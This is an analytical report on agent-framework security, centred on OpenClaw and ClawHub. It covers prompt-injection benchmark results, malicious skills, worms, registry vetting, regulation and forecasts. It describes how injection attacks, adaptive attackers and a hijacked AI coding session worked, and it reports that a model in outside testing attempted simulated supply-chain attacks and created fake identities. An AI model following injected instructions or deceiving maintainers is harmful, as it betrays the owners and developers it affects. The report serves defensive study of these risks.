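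An agent has to read untrusted text to be useful, so much of its safety depends on the model's ability to distinguish information from instructions. No earlier ecosystem had quite this problem. A malicious web page could attack a browser extension through a flaw in its code, but the developer could fix the flaw.

### How well current models resist injection

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The problem remains, but the best models have become much more resistant to it.

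The clearest improvement is in tests where a model operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. That percentage matches 11 out of 14, and Anthropic still runs this kind of test on 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, so its newer results are probably comparable. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, released later that year, each in a different scenario.

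Results differ widely on other tests. The security company Gray Swan has a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models, and an adaptive attacker, a program that improves its attacks by trial and error. OpenAI runs its own tests of indirect injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the model reads. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of these in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's resistance at 97.13% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds.

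| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set, within 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan's fixed set, within 15 attempts | Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan's newer adaptive attacker, coding tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 57%, or 13% with an injection filter |
| Anthropic's browser tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6%, or none with full safeguards |
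| OpenAI's indirect tests | GPT-6 Sol | 2.9% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

Claude leads in the results Anthropic published, while Google's and OpenAI's newest models do better in PromptArmor's. The two tests covered different model versions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the ranking depends on who chose the attacks. PromptArmor sells AI security and designed its benchmark to defeat models that pass older benchmarks. Fixed attacks probably understate the danger from an attacker who adapts to the target. Gray Swan's adaptive attacker overstates it, because it trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each.

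Every successful attack behind the 57% came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse had diverted about 64% of the requests in that test to it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the filter did not divert requests at random, so Fable 5.1 may have received attacks that were easier to resist. Still, the filter made the system more vulnerable to these attacks, because the weakest model that handled requests determined how well the whole system resisted them.

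This matters for OpenClaw because its owners choose their own model, and some will choose a cheap or old one. Anthropic runs injection filters in many of its products, but an owner who connects OpenClaw directly to Claude may not get them. Hosted models do have an advantage over routers and cameras that nobody patches, because an owner can switch to a more resistant model without waiting for an OpenClaw release.

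Even a low failure rate adds up over many attempts. If each attack succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

$$P(n)=1-(1-q)^n$$

If attacks were independent, 25 attempts at GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% success rate would give a 52% chance of at least one success. But attacks on the same model are not independent, because attacks on some tasks always fail. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, which would imply 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. An attacker can also send the same email to thousands of agents, so even a 1% success rate would yield victims.

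### Models that review uploads and find flaws

The strongest reason to expect agent registries to harden faster is that language models can review releases with little human labor. Checking 3,000 ClawHub releases a day by hand would take more than 60 full-time reviewers at the ten minutes per item assumed for npm, and the OpenClaw Foundation has named only ten staff. A language model can read both the code and the written instructions, which Google's Bouncer couldn't do for Android apps in 2012. Without such models, ClawHub could hardly have introduced a check on the code and instructions of every release within five months.

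Pandey and colleagues provide some evidence of how reliable this kind of review is. They read 140 randomly chosen skills that their model had cleared and found no missed threats, so probably no more than about 2.1% of all the cleared skills were threats. With 5,971 skills cleared, that limit still allows for about 125 missed threats, more than a third of the number the model flagged. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same for 84% of them, and most of the changes involved skills already close to the threshold.

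*MalSkillBench* reports worse results because its attacks were planted to cover many methods, including those that real attackers rarely use. A reviewer that fails on subtle instructions can still score very well on a registry that contains hardly any. Running the skills doesn't make up for this weakness either. Pandey and colleagues flagged 336 skills for malicious intent by reading or running them, but only 11 were flagged by both methods. ClawHub's own scanners disagree with each other about as much.

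AI also finds flaws in the frameworks themselves sooner, as AISLE's system did for OpenClaw. But a fix protects owners only after they install it, and many OpenClaw owners were slow to do so.

Registry owners can now copy defences that others spent years developing. OpenClaw could start scanning within days because VirusTotal already existed. However, registries do not always copy defences quickly, as npm's late adoption of trusted publishing showed. Prompt injection also has no established remedy that a new framework could copy.

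### The attackers' use of AI

Attackers have the same models, but there is less evidence of what they gain than the headlines suggest. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, analysed 405 malware samples for Unit 42. All involved AI somehow, from programs that merely imitated an AI brand to programs in which a model chose the next action. Only 12 had appeared on real computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, which says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The other 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of the collection consisted of demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions.

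The 12 are malware samples, not victims, and one sample can infect many machines. They also came from computers with commercial protection, which many people who run OpenClaw at home don't have. Malware written by a model may look like any other malware, so a search for signs of AI could miss it. A malicious skill doesn't need its own AI, because it uses the victim's agent. Unit 42's result is good evidence that malware with visible AI components was still rare in August, but we can learn little from it about how much AI helps attackers prepare.

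Models could help attackers most with deception, such as the approach that gave a stranger control of event-stream. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes outside evaluations in which OpenAI's model attempted simulated attacks on maintainers and created fake identities. A model that can do this could approach hundreds of maintainers at once.

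Finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI assessed Astra against a threshold it calls Critical. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A maintainer with such a model could fix flaws before anyone abused them, but attackers could still exploit copies that users had not updated. Defenders are better placed at a registry, where they can examine every upload before release. AI is therefore likely to speed up vetting more than it protects installations that people rarely update.

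### Laws and official guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers agent software that is supplied commercially, but not free software that its developers don't make money from. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably an "open-source software steward", which the Act defines as an organisation that provides lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities, but the authorities can't fine them under the Act. From December 2027, companies that sell products built on OpenClaw will have all the duties of a manufacturer, including choosing open-source components carefully.

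Registries have even fewer duties. Under the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, so the Act probably doesn't require ClawHub to vet anything. The Act also defines software as computer code, so a court might decide that a skill containing only instructions written in English isn't software.

The US standards agency, NIST, can advise companies but can't compel them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped create Gray Swan's benchmark, asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and announced an initiative on agent standards that February. The center's predecessor had shown in an experiment published in January 2025 that a fixed test is not enough. It raised the success rate of attacks on an agent from 11% to 81% by designing new attacks for the agent's model. Voluntary guidance can lead to law, as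 the European standard for connected devices did, but that can take years.

China acted sooner and aimed its measures mainly at users. Its industry ministry warned about badly configured OpenClaw installations in early February 2026, about a week after the surge. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing the program on office computers. Meanwhile, some local governments were proposing subsidies for businesses that built on OpenClaw. The state could move this quickly because it was instructing its own institutions. The notices reduce the harm a hijacked agent could do inside a bank, but they place no duty on ClawHub, skill publishers or OpenClaw's developers.

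## What the record predicts for agent frameworks

No law yet requires ClawHub to verify its publishers or OpenClaw to turn on its sandbox, so the timing of both depends on the OpenClaw Foundation. How long older registries waited before acting gives a rough idea of when the foundation might act. Each question below names a product, a condition and a deadline so that readers can check the forecast later.

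### Five questions

OpenClaw may not stay the most popular framework. Its documentation around the October release, *v2026.10.1*, already includes a page comparing it with a rival, Hermes Agent. The questions therefore name OpenClaw and ClawHub instead of "the leading framework" and "the largest registry". If either changes its name, the questions apply to its successor. If either closes, the questions about it are void.

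Each question has two deadlines, 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028, and a rule counts only if it is in force by the deadline. In February 2026, the obvious question was whether ClawHub would start checking every skill before release. It has apparently done so since June, so that question is not included.

| Question | Resolves "yes" if | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | ClawHub accepts releases only from accounts, old ones included, that have passed an identity check or must use two-factor login | A minimum account age; proof required only for disputed names |
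| Compulsory signing | OpenClaw by default refuses to install a ClawHub skill without a valid signature from its publisher or from ClawHub | A fingerprint alone; a rule for plugins only |
| Sandbox by default | A new installation runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, including in the main session | Advice to turn it on |
| Self-spreading attack | Malware uses credentials stolen from its victims to publish itself in at least 100 skills or MCP server packages from at least 10 publishers | One attacker uploading many copies |
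| Lower malicious share | The latest study of at least 50,000 ClawHub skills confirms fewer than 0.5% as malicious | Unconfirmed scanner alerts |

ClawHub already has a limited form of publisher verification. According to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an automatically generated news item, Manifold Security reported in June that 23 plugins by outsiders had names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". Nobody had found malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, removed all 23 by 19 June and opened a procedure for brands to claim their names. OpenClaw asks claimants for public proof, which its staff review. This helps companies recover their names, but it doesn't verify the thousands of publishers whose names nobody disputes.

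The wording on sandboxes matters because OpenClaw's sandbox has three modes. The default is "off", "non-main" covers every session except the agent's main one, and "all" covers that too. Group chats run in separate sessions, so "non-main" would limit what a stranger in a group chat could make the agent do, but not what a malicious email could make it do if the agent read the email in its main session. OpenClaw's *Configuration* still listed "off" as the default in September, after the release of OpenClaw 2.0.

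Several attacks in 2026 came close to the kind of self-spreading in question, but none qualified. The Miasma worm infected Red Hat packages and then 73 Microsoft repositories in under two minutes, according to Clubic's *Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026). The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) described an attacker who took over a running AI coding session, stole GitHub tokens and used them to spread the Shai-Hulud npm worm. That attack began with an agent but infected ordinary code repositories. The TrojanPony campaign used skills in 487 repositories, but the attackers published the copies themselves.

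### From waiting times to probabilities

The simplest model assumes that a registry that hasn't yet taken a step is equally likely to take it in any month. If λ is the monthly rate, the probability that the registry takes the step within *t* months is

$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

The estimate of λ is the number of registries that took the step divided by the total number of months that all registries waited for it, including registries that are still waiting.

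Seven registries have usable records on publisher verification. Apple waited zero months, OpenAI at most 12, Chrome about 140 and Android about 176. npm has waited 203 months without finishing, the official MCP registry 14 and ClawHub 11. That makes four steps in 556 months, so λ is about 0.0072. The end of 2027 is 13 months away, which gives

$$P = 1-e^{-0.0072\times 13}\approx 0.09$$

| Assumption | Steps | Months waited | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
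|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven registries | 4 | 556 | 9% | 16% |
| Without npm | 4 | 353 | 14% | 25% |
| Without Apple | 3 | 556 | 7% | 13% |
| Without Apple and OpenAI | 2 | 544 | 5% | 9% |
| All seven, with agents three times as fast | 4 | 556 | 24% | 42% |

Removing npm raises the estimate by half, which is a lot for a single case. The argument for removing Apple is better, because Apple verified publishers from its first day, as OpenAI may have. ClawHub opened without verification, so 5% is probably the fairer starting point for 2027.

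A constant rate also fits this record badly, because no registry completed the step between its 13th month and its 139th. If that pattern holds, even 5% seems high for a registry entering its second year.

But the calendar date may matter more than a registry's age. Chrome, Android and OpenAI all took the step after 2020, when registries of every age were tightening their login rules. Counting only from January 2021 gives three steps in 144 months, and probabilities of 24% and 41%, almost the same as assuming that agents move three times as fast. That start date raises the estimates because it includes Chrome, which took the step seven months later. Starting in September 2021 excludes Chrome and gives 19% and 34%, still far above 5% and 9%. I can't tell from so few cases whether to count by age or by date, so the range has to cover most of both sets of estimates.

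### The estimates

The last two columns are original estimates, made by adjusting the historical rates. They are judgements and no outside forecaster has endorsed them.

| Question | Historical rate, 2027 and 2028 | Estimate for end of 2027 | Estimate for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | 5–9%, 9–16% | 10–25% | 20–40% |
| Compulsory signing | 4%, 7% | 10–25% | 20–45% |
| Sandbox by default | 6%, 11% | 5–15% | 12–30% |
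| Self-spreading attack | 7–93%, 12–99% | 10–25% | 20–45% |
| Lower malicious share, if someone measures it | None | 55–75% | 50–75% |

The estimate for publisher verification is above the historical rate because of the recent trend and because ClawHub could comply easily. It already relies on GitHub logins, so it could refuse GitHub accounts without two-factor login and wouldn't need to check identity documents. The estimate remains low because OpenClaw still describes ClawHub as "open to publishing" and has given no date for such a rule.

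Firefox is the only registry in the comparison known to have made signing compulsory after opening without it. That took 133 months, while npm, the MCP registry and ClawHub have gone a combined 228 months without requiring publishers to sign. One such change in 361 months gives a 4% chance that ClawHub will require signing by the end of 2027. An argument for a much higher estimate is that ClawHub could sign each skill itself after checking it, as Mozilla does for Firefox, with no work for authors. The estimate isn't higher because signing was already a proposal in May and ClawHub still doesn't appear to have it.

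Only npm and OpenClaw are useful for estimating how soon OpenClaw will turn on its sandbox by default, because Apple, Android and Chrome restricted add-ons from the start. npm changed its default on install scripts after 198 months and OpenClaw has gone at least nine without changing its sandbox default, which gives a combined rate of one change in 207 months. OpenClaw's fast development is a reason to estimate a higher rate, but the sandbox is awkward to turn on for everyone. It normally needs Docker, a separate program for running software in containers. People who installed OpenClaw through npm have to build the container image themselves, and sandboxed commands fail until they do. The container also has no network connection by default, so many skills would stop working. These settings are good for security, but they would give someone who wants help with their inbox a terrible first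 experience.

The historical record is almost no help in predicting a self-spreading attack. npm went 188 months before its first large worm, which implies a 7% chance of one within 13 months. Since September 2025 it has had at least three that each hit more than 100 packages, and that rate implies a 93% chance. The main uncertainty is whether such worms will move to skills and MCP servers. The publication of Miasma's code makes imitation easier, and existing worms can already infect MCP servers distributed through npm, because those servers are npm packages.

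A worm that spread only through skills would spread less easily, because most people who install skills don't publish any. Suppose 500 people install an infected skill before ClawHub removes it, one in 1,000 of them has publishing credentials the worm can steal, and each of those publishers has four skills. Each infected skill then leads to two more on average, and the worm grows. If ClawHub removes each infected skill after 200 installations, the average falls to 0.8 and the worm dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show why quick removal could matter more than catching every upload.

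Readers can score each estimate with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the middle of the estimated range, as a probability, and *o* is 1 if the outcome is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Five related questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

### A new rule may not reduce harm

The share of malicious skills is a separate question because adopting the rules in the table is neither necessary nor sufficient to make ClawHub's users safer. *From Instructions to Exploits* put the share at 0.95% in April, but most of those skills are no longer available. In a registry of about 66,000 skills, roughly 330 malicious ones would have to be available at once for the share to exceed 0.5%. It will probably stay below that threshold, but one successful campaign just before a study would be enough to push it over, since ClawHavoc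 alone had 335 malicious skills. A new study should use the April study's definition and exclude releases that OpenClaw lists as quarantined, revoked or hidden.

Even a lower share would only cover ClawHub. TrojanPony's fake skills were on GitHub, where ClawHub's rules don't apply. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes working copies of popular coding skills that were advertised as improved editions and passed three security scanners. Each contained a genuine updater from the text editor Notepad++, whose valid digital signature didn't cover the malicious library the attackers had put beside it. The updater loaded the library, which installed a program for stealing passwords.

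### What analyst firms predict

The most specific published forecasts come from Gartner, a research and consulting firm, and concern harm inside companies. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It expected 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. These forecasts imply that the shares will grow by about 41% and 50% a year, respectively. Because they are shares of applications, they aren't growing just because companies are using more AI.

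Gartner blamed the growing use of MCP, which it said put ease of use ahead of security. That argument is reasonable, but the announcement doesn't define "minor" or "major" or explain where the 2025 figures come from, so outsiders can't check the forecast. The announcement also directs clients to Gartner's research on MCP security and advertises three of its conferences. Gartner may still be right, but it profits when managers worry about the problem and has little to lose from a forecast that nobody can check.

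Gartner has kept the number in another of its forecasts but changed the explanation. In December 2024, Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reported Gartner's prediction that by 2028, 25% of company breaches would come from outsiders or malicious insiders abusing AI agents. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) again predicted 25% by 2028, but attributed the breaches to "agent-based attack surfaces" and poorly managed machine identities.

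In March, Gartner (2026) also predicted that half of companies' work on responding to security incidents would involve custom-built AI applications by 2028. This forecast is hard to test against the one about 25% of breaches because the two cover slightly different categories. If they covered the same cases, each would take three times as much work as an ordinary breach.

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner's, made a prediction with a closer deadline. In *Predictions 2026*, it predicted that a company's use of agents would cause a public breach and lead to dismissals during 2026. The prediction concerns a company's own agents exposing data, accidentally or deliberately, rather than criminals using agents to attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester*. The breach would be easy to verify, but the dismissals would be harder because companies seldom say publicly why someone left.

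Security vendors have a more direct interest in such warnings. Underhill (2026), in *SpyCloud Warns of AI and Identity Threats in 2027*, covers a vendor's list that includes attacks bypassing two-factor login, stolen AI credentials and growing risks from agents. Most of this is plausible, and the first item is a useful warning about the publisher verification question, because two-factor login is one way to satisfy it. But the prediction that agent risks will grow is almost certain to come true, because it doesn't specify by how much.

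These forecasts are consistent with the estimates above. Incidents inside companies could rise as Gartner expects, particularly if companies connect agents to more of their data, even while ClawHub adopts stricter rules.

### If agents move much faster

The assumption that agents move three times as fast could be far too cautious. ClawHub began mandatory vetting more than ten times as fast as Android or npm. If it stayed ten times as fast, the formula would put publisher verification at 61% by the end of 2027 and 83% by the end of 2028.

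OpenClaw's developers shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or one every 2.2 days (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*). They then spent nearly seven weeks on a single release that contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. ClawBeat reports that they fixed every actionable fault from the Trail of Bits audit, including in the long-term-support version that cautious companies use. Given how much code they changed in those seven weeks, they could add signing in a month.

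Customers may also push OpenClaw to improve its security. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings in Microsoft's and Nvidia's OpenClaw products. The companies could pay to add these settings themselves, but it would be cheaper for them if OpenClaw included the settings for everyone. If customers do push, signing and publisher verification would both arrive in 2027 and the sandbox in 2028.

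### If progress stalls

ClawHub's early speed may be misleading because it took the easy steps first. Publisher verification requires more from authors than scanning does, and a sandbox takes abilities away from users, who have already complained about milder limits. OpenClaw has reason to worry that people will leave for Hermes Agent.

OpenClaw 2.0 was also the best opportunity so far to change the sandbox default. Rudolph writes that the release touched every part of the program, including security, and that the developers began by making installation simpler. They left the sandbox off by default. If the developers didn't accept the inconvenience of a sandbox in the project's largest update, they may not accept it in a smaller one. Fast development also brings risks, since 569 of the release's 933 contributors were new to the project and somebody has to review their work.

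The midpoints of the ranges give a 37% chance that OpenClaw and ClawHub will adopt none of the three rules by the end of 2028, if the decisions are independent. The true figure is probably higher, perhaps 45%, because the same foundation makes all three decisions and reluctance to inconvenience people would affect each of them.

A large attack could overcome that reluctance, just as ClawHavoc prompted the first scanning. If a self-spreading attack of the stated size happened before the end of 2027, the chance of publisher verification by the end of 2028 would rise from about 30% to perhaps 50%, but not much further. npm has had several such worms and still lets some publishers publish without a second factor.

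## Indicators worth tracking

Most of the forecast questions are about whether ClawHub or OpenClaw has adopted a rule, but a rule can be in force for years without making anyone safer. The eight indicators below would measure safety more directly. Most have no published value in this form, although ClawHub and OpenClaw already collect much of the data. The thresholds are this report's own judgements, except the one for installs, which is Google Play's rate of harmful installs in 2018.

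| Indicator | Definition | Who has the data | Sign of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uploads | Malicious uploads in a month ÷ all uploads that month, under one unchanged scanner | ClawHub | Below 0.5% of the uploads that pass its check |
| Time to removal | Median time for which users could install a malicious version | ClawHub | Under 24 hours |
| Installs before removal | Installs of malicious versions, as a number and as a share of all installs | ClawHub | Share below 0.04% |
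| Verified publishing | Installs of releases with a verified publisher or provenance ÷ all installs | ClawHub | Above 90% |
| Open installations | Reachable installations that need no login ÷ all reachable installations | Scanning companies | Below 1% |
| Patching within 30 days | Installations updated within 30 days of a fix ÷ all those in use when it came out | OpenClaw | Above 80% |
| Repeated flaws | Advisories for code written after developers had fixed the same type of flaw in the same component ÷ all advisories | Anyone with the code history | Halves within a year |
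| Confirmed exploitation | OpenClaw flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | CISA | No entries while use grows |

### Malicious uploads and how long they stay up

ClawHub has not published what share of its new uploads are malicious. The dataset from Koc and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, but it covers only the latest version of each skill on one day in May, so it leaves out malicious versions that publishers had already replaced. In October, VirusTotal classed 18.5% of the skills submitted to it as malicious, but those submissions aren't a random sample of any registry.

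Every measurement has to use the same scanner, because small changes in how it judges skills can outweigh any real trend. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious in June and only one malicious. A slightly stricter model could label thousands of those same skills malicious. The scanner used for measuring should also be separate from the one that decides what to publish. Otherwise the malicious share of published skills will always be zero, because the scanner will already have blocked every skill it labels malicious.

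However, a scanner that isn't updated will miss more as attacks change. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills, only written instructions. If attackers move from code to text, a scanner built for code will flag a smaller share of uploads even if security hasn't improved. ClawHub could run the old and new scanners side by side for a month before switching. If the old one flags 0.4% of uploads and the new one 0.6%, analysts can multiply the earlier figures by 1.5 for a rough comparison.

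It's tempting to correct for a scanner's errors instead. From the share of skills flagged (*q*), the share of problem skills caught (*s*) and the share of harmless ones cleared (*c*), the true share would be

$$p=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Correcting the scanners' results with the error rates that Xiong and Zhang measured on 276 skills gives a malicious share of around 40% for the language-model scanner and a negative share for VirusTotal. A negative share is impossible, so those error rates can't hold for the whole registry. To estimate the share without relying on a scanner, ClawHub would need people to check a random sample of uploads. The estimate would be imprecise, because even 1,000 skills would contain only about five malicious ones if the share were 0.5%.

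The only data on time to removal are individual cases and one rough bound. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, ClawHub removed a skill named "clawhub" a day after a Snyk researcher identified it on 2 February. Unit 42 found that the skill JFrog disclosed in March was still available in mid-May, at least six weeks later. The bound comes from the 627 malicious skills found in April, most of which were gone within 86 days of the count, though some may have been up for months before it.

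Banning a single publisher can determine the median time to removal. *From Instructions to Exploits* found the 627 skills concentrated among a few publishers, and every skill from the two largest was gone by July. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also observed that attackers republish the same skill under new names. If each copy lasts a day and the next appears that evening, the median is only one day, even though the malware is almost always available. Measuring how long each campaign lasts, as well as each listing, would reveal this. ClawHub should also exclude uploads that it blocks before release, because counting them as removals after zero minutes could bring the median down to zero.

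### Installs before removal

As with npm packages, installs are a better guide to harm than the number of malicious items. If a registry has *N* skills, a share *m* of them are malicious, and each malicious skill gets *k* installs before removal, the total is *Nmk*. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Skills in the registry | 10,000 | 100,000 |
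| Malicious share | 1% | 0.2% |
| Malicious skills | 100 | 200 |
| Installs of each before removal | 50 | 200 |
| Installs of malicious skills | 5,000 | 40,000 |

The share of skills that were malicious fell by four-fifths, but installs of malicious skills rose eightfold because the registry grew tenfold and each malicious skill reached four times as many people.

Whether a typical user was worse off depends on how often people installed the honest skills. If honest skills also rose from 50 installs each to 200, total installs rose from 500,000 to 20 million and the malicious share fell from 1% to 0.2%. There were then more victims, but the risk per install was one-fifth of what it had been. If honest skills stayed at 50 installs each, the malicious share fell only to about 0.8%. The indicator therefore needs both the number of malicious installs and their share of all installs.

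A few popular skills can dominate total downloads. Based on Xiong and Zhang's figures, the most-downloaded 1% of ClawHub's skills averaged about 20,000 downloads each in June, roughly 40 times the median. The malicious skill named "clawhub" had 7,743 downloads when Snyk found it, more than the almost 7,000 that OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* reports for all of one prolific account's malicious skills combined.

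The largest published figures come from Skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar specified that the 1.7 million installs of one family of malicious skills there were an aggregate, not the number of people affected. Someone who installed five of the skills, or one skill on five machines, could be counted five times.

ClawHub's own counter misses some installs. According to ClawHub's *Telemetry*, it records an install only if the user is logged in to the command-line program and has not turned reporting off. OpenClaw adds that ClawHub discards installs reported through Skills.sh and never lowers a count when someone uninstalls a skill. An apparently older OpenClaw page describes a second counter for current installs, which dropped any folder that had not reported for 120 days. Joining the two series will show a change caused by the different counting rules rather than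 by users.

### Publishers, logins and updates

Verified publishing should be weighted by installs because publishers differ widely in size. In the sample of skills that Pandey and colleagues studied, the median publisher had one listing and the largest had 266. An unweighted share of verified publishers would mostly reflect people with a single listing.

The latest value for the share of skills tied to a verified identity is close to zero. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) found that no marketplace tied publication to a verified identity. By 5 February, twelve accounts had uploaded at least 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub, 677 of them from a single account, and nothing distinguished these accounts in advance from honest newcomers. OpenAI now verifies plugin developers, but ClawHub has no such rule for skills. Xiong and Zhang found an owner's name on 99.82% of ClawHub's listings, but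 the name only shows which account uploaded the skill and doesn't verify who controls it.

A rising share would make compulsory signing or verification more likely, since fewer publishers would object. Those requirements would do less against stolen accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the TrojanPony attackers used a stolen GitHub token to put their malware in 20 repositories belonging to real developers, who would have passed an identity check.

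There is no recent figure for the share of exposed installations without a login. Censys wrote in January that most of the installations it could reach required a token, but it gave no percentage. A fall in the share would suggest that safer defaults were reaching users. It could also mean that owners had moved their agents out of scanners' view. Many reportedly did so with Cloudflare Tunnels, a service that gives remote access without opening the machine to the internet, but nobody counted how many.

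OpenClaw is well placed to measure patching because each installation with automatic update checks on sends it a version number about once a day. It has not published the share of installations running a fixed version 30 days after the fix is released. The nearest public figure is from February, when about 63% of exposed installations were still vulnerable eleven days after a fix. If the 30-day share rose above 80%, a newly disclosed flaw would be much less useful to attackers.

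The update checks leave out owners who have turned them off, who are probably slower to update. The version number alone doesn't identify a machine, so OpenClaw would need another way to tell old installations from new ones. An outside scan has a worse gap. VirusTotal recently identified about 5.1 million internet addresses running the web language PHP, but roughly four in five hid their version, so a patching rate based on the rest might be badly wrong.

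### Repeated flaws and confirmed exploitation

A plain count of repeat flaws mostly reflects how many advisories a project has, so the indicator in the table includes only flaws in code written after an earlier fix. Nobody has calculated this indicator for OpenClaw.

Recent records show why this indicator is needed. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists an OpenClaw flaw that let attackers run permitted programs with forbidden arguments. A second GCVE record describes combined command options that bypassed a related check. OpenClaw fixed both flaws in version 2026.5.12. According to vuln.today, a forbidden command could hide behind a permitted one in the Windows companion program until version 2026.7.1.

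These three faults look like the same mistake. But the first two may have been found during a single clean-up of old code, which would be good news, and the third was in a separate program. A high share of repeated mistakes in new code would support the argument that OpenClaw's scattered permission checks keep producing faults.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only if it has a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence that attackers have used it. None of OpenClaw's flaws has qualified. A first entry would be strong evidence of real attacks, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of safety, because CISA keeps the catalogue mainly to tell US government agencies what to fix.

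CISA also gives individual flaws one of three ratings: no known exploitation, public attack code, or active exploitation. These ratings could give an earlier warning than the catalogue. CISA rated both June flaws "none", along with a third that let an authorised user read files outside the permitted folders (GCVE). It assigned all three ratings within three days of publication, so they are little evidence of what attackers did later unless CISA revisits them.

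### Early warnings and late results

Logins, patching and verified publishing are leading indicators because they show how easily an attack could succeed and can change before one happens. Confirmed exploitation and installs before removal are lagging indicators because they can be counted only after someone has been attacked and the attack has been noticed. Malicious uploads fall in between, since a rise shows that attackers are active, perhaps before they have reached many people.

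If the leading indicators improve for a year and the lagging ones don't, attackers have probably found another route. But the lagging indicators can also get worse when detection improves, because a registry that finds more old malware will report more past installs of it even if people are now safer.

An indicator can also record that a rule exists without measuring its result. Review coverage, for example, doesn't measure how well the reviews detect problems. Xiong and Zhang found an automated review status on 99.51% of ClawHub's listings, but about 24% of the skills in their test pool that no scanner had flagged still needed attention.

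### Totals that reveal little

Raw advisory counts are among the weakest measures, because they also depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. The total varies by source as well. Exploit Intel tracks 477 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, while other sources list 629 or 680. Totals of blocked items are no better, as the app stores' yearly figures showed.

Security vendors usually report the number of malicious skills without giving the total number of skills. The figure in the title of *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) comes from the security company Acronis. If all 575 had been on ClawHub at once, they would have made up about 20% of the registry at the start of February but less than 1% in July.

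Copies also inflate totals. Of the 487 repositories that still carried TrojanPony's malware in late November, 413 were forks, copies that anyone can make on GitHub with a click. The total of 487 shows how hard the malware is to remove, but it greatly overstates the number of separate attacks.

### What incident databases miss

The best-known collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, groups reports of the same event into one entry, and the OECD's incident monitor searches news articles automatically. These collections are useful for finding cases but poor for measuring how often incidents happen. A campaign of 300 malicious skills may count as one incident, the same as a single deleted inbox. If journalists lose interest in agents, the count can fall while attacks continue.

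MITRE, an American research organisation, gives more technical detail in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But ATLAS includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks, so the number of cases isn't a count of real incidents either.

CVE listings and CISA's catalogue usually leave out malicious skills, however many people install them. A CVE entry normally describes a flaw in software, and a skill written to steal passwords works as its author intended. The OSV database does record malicious packages, including the npm package postmark-mcp, but there seems to be no equivalent public record that tracks malicious skills across registries.

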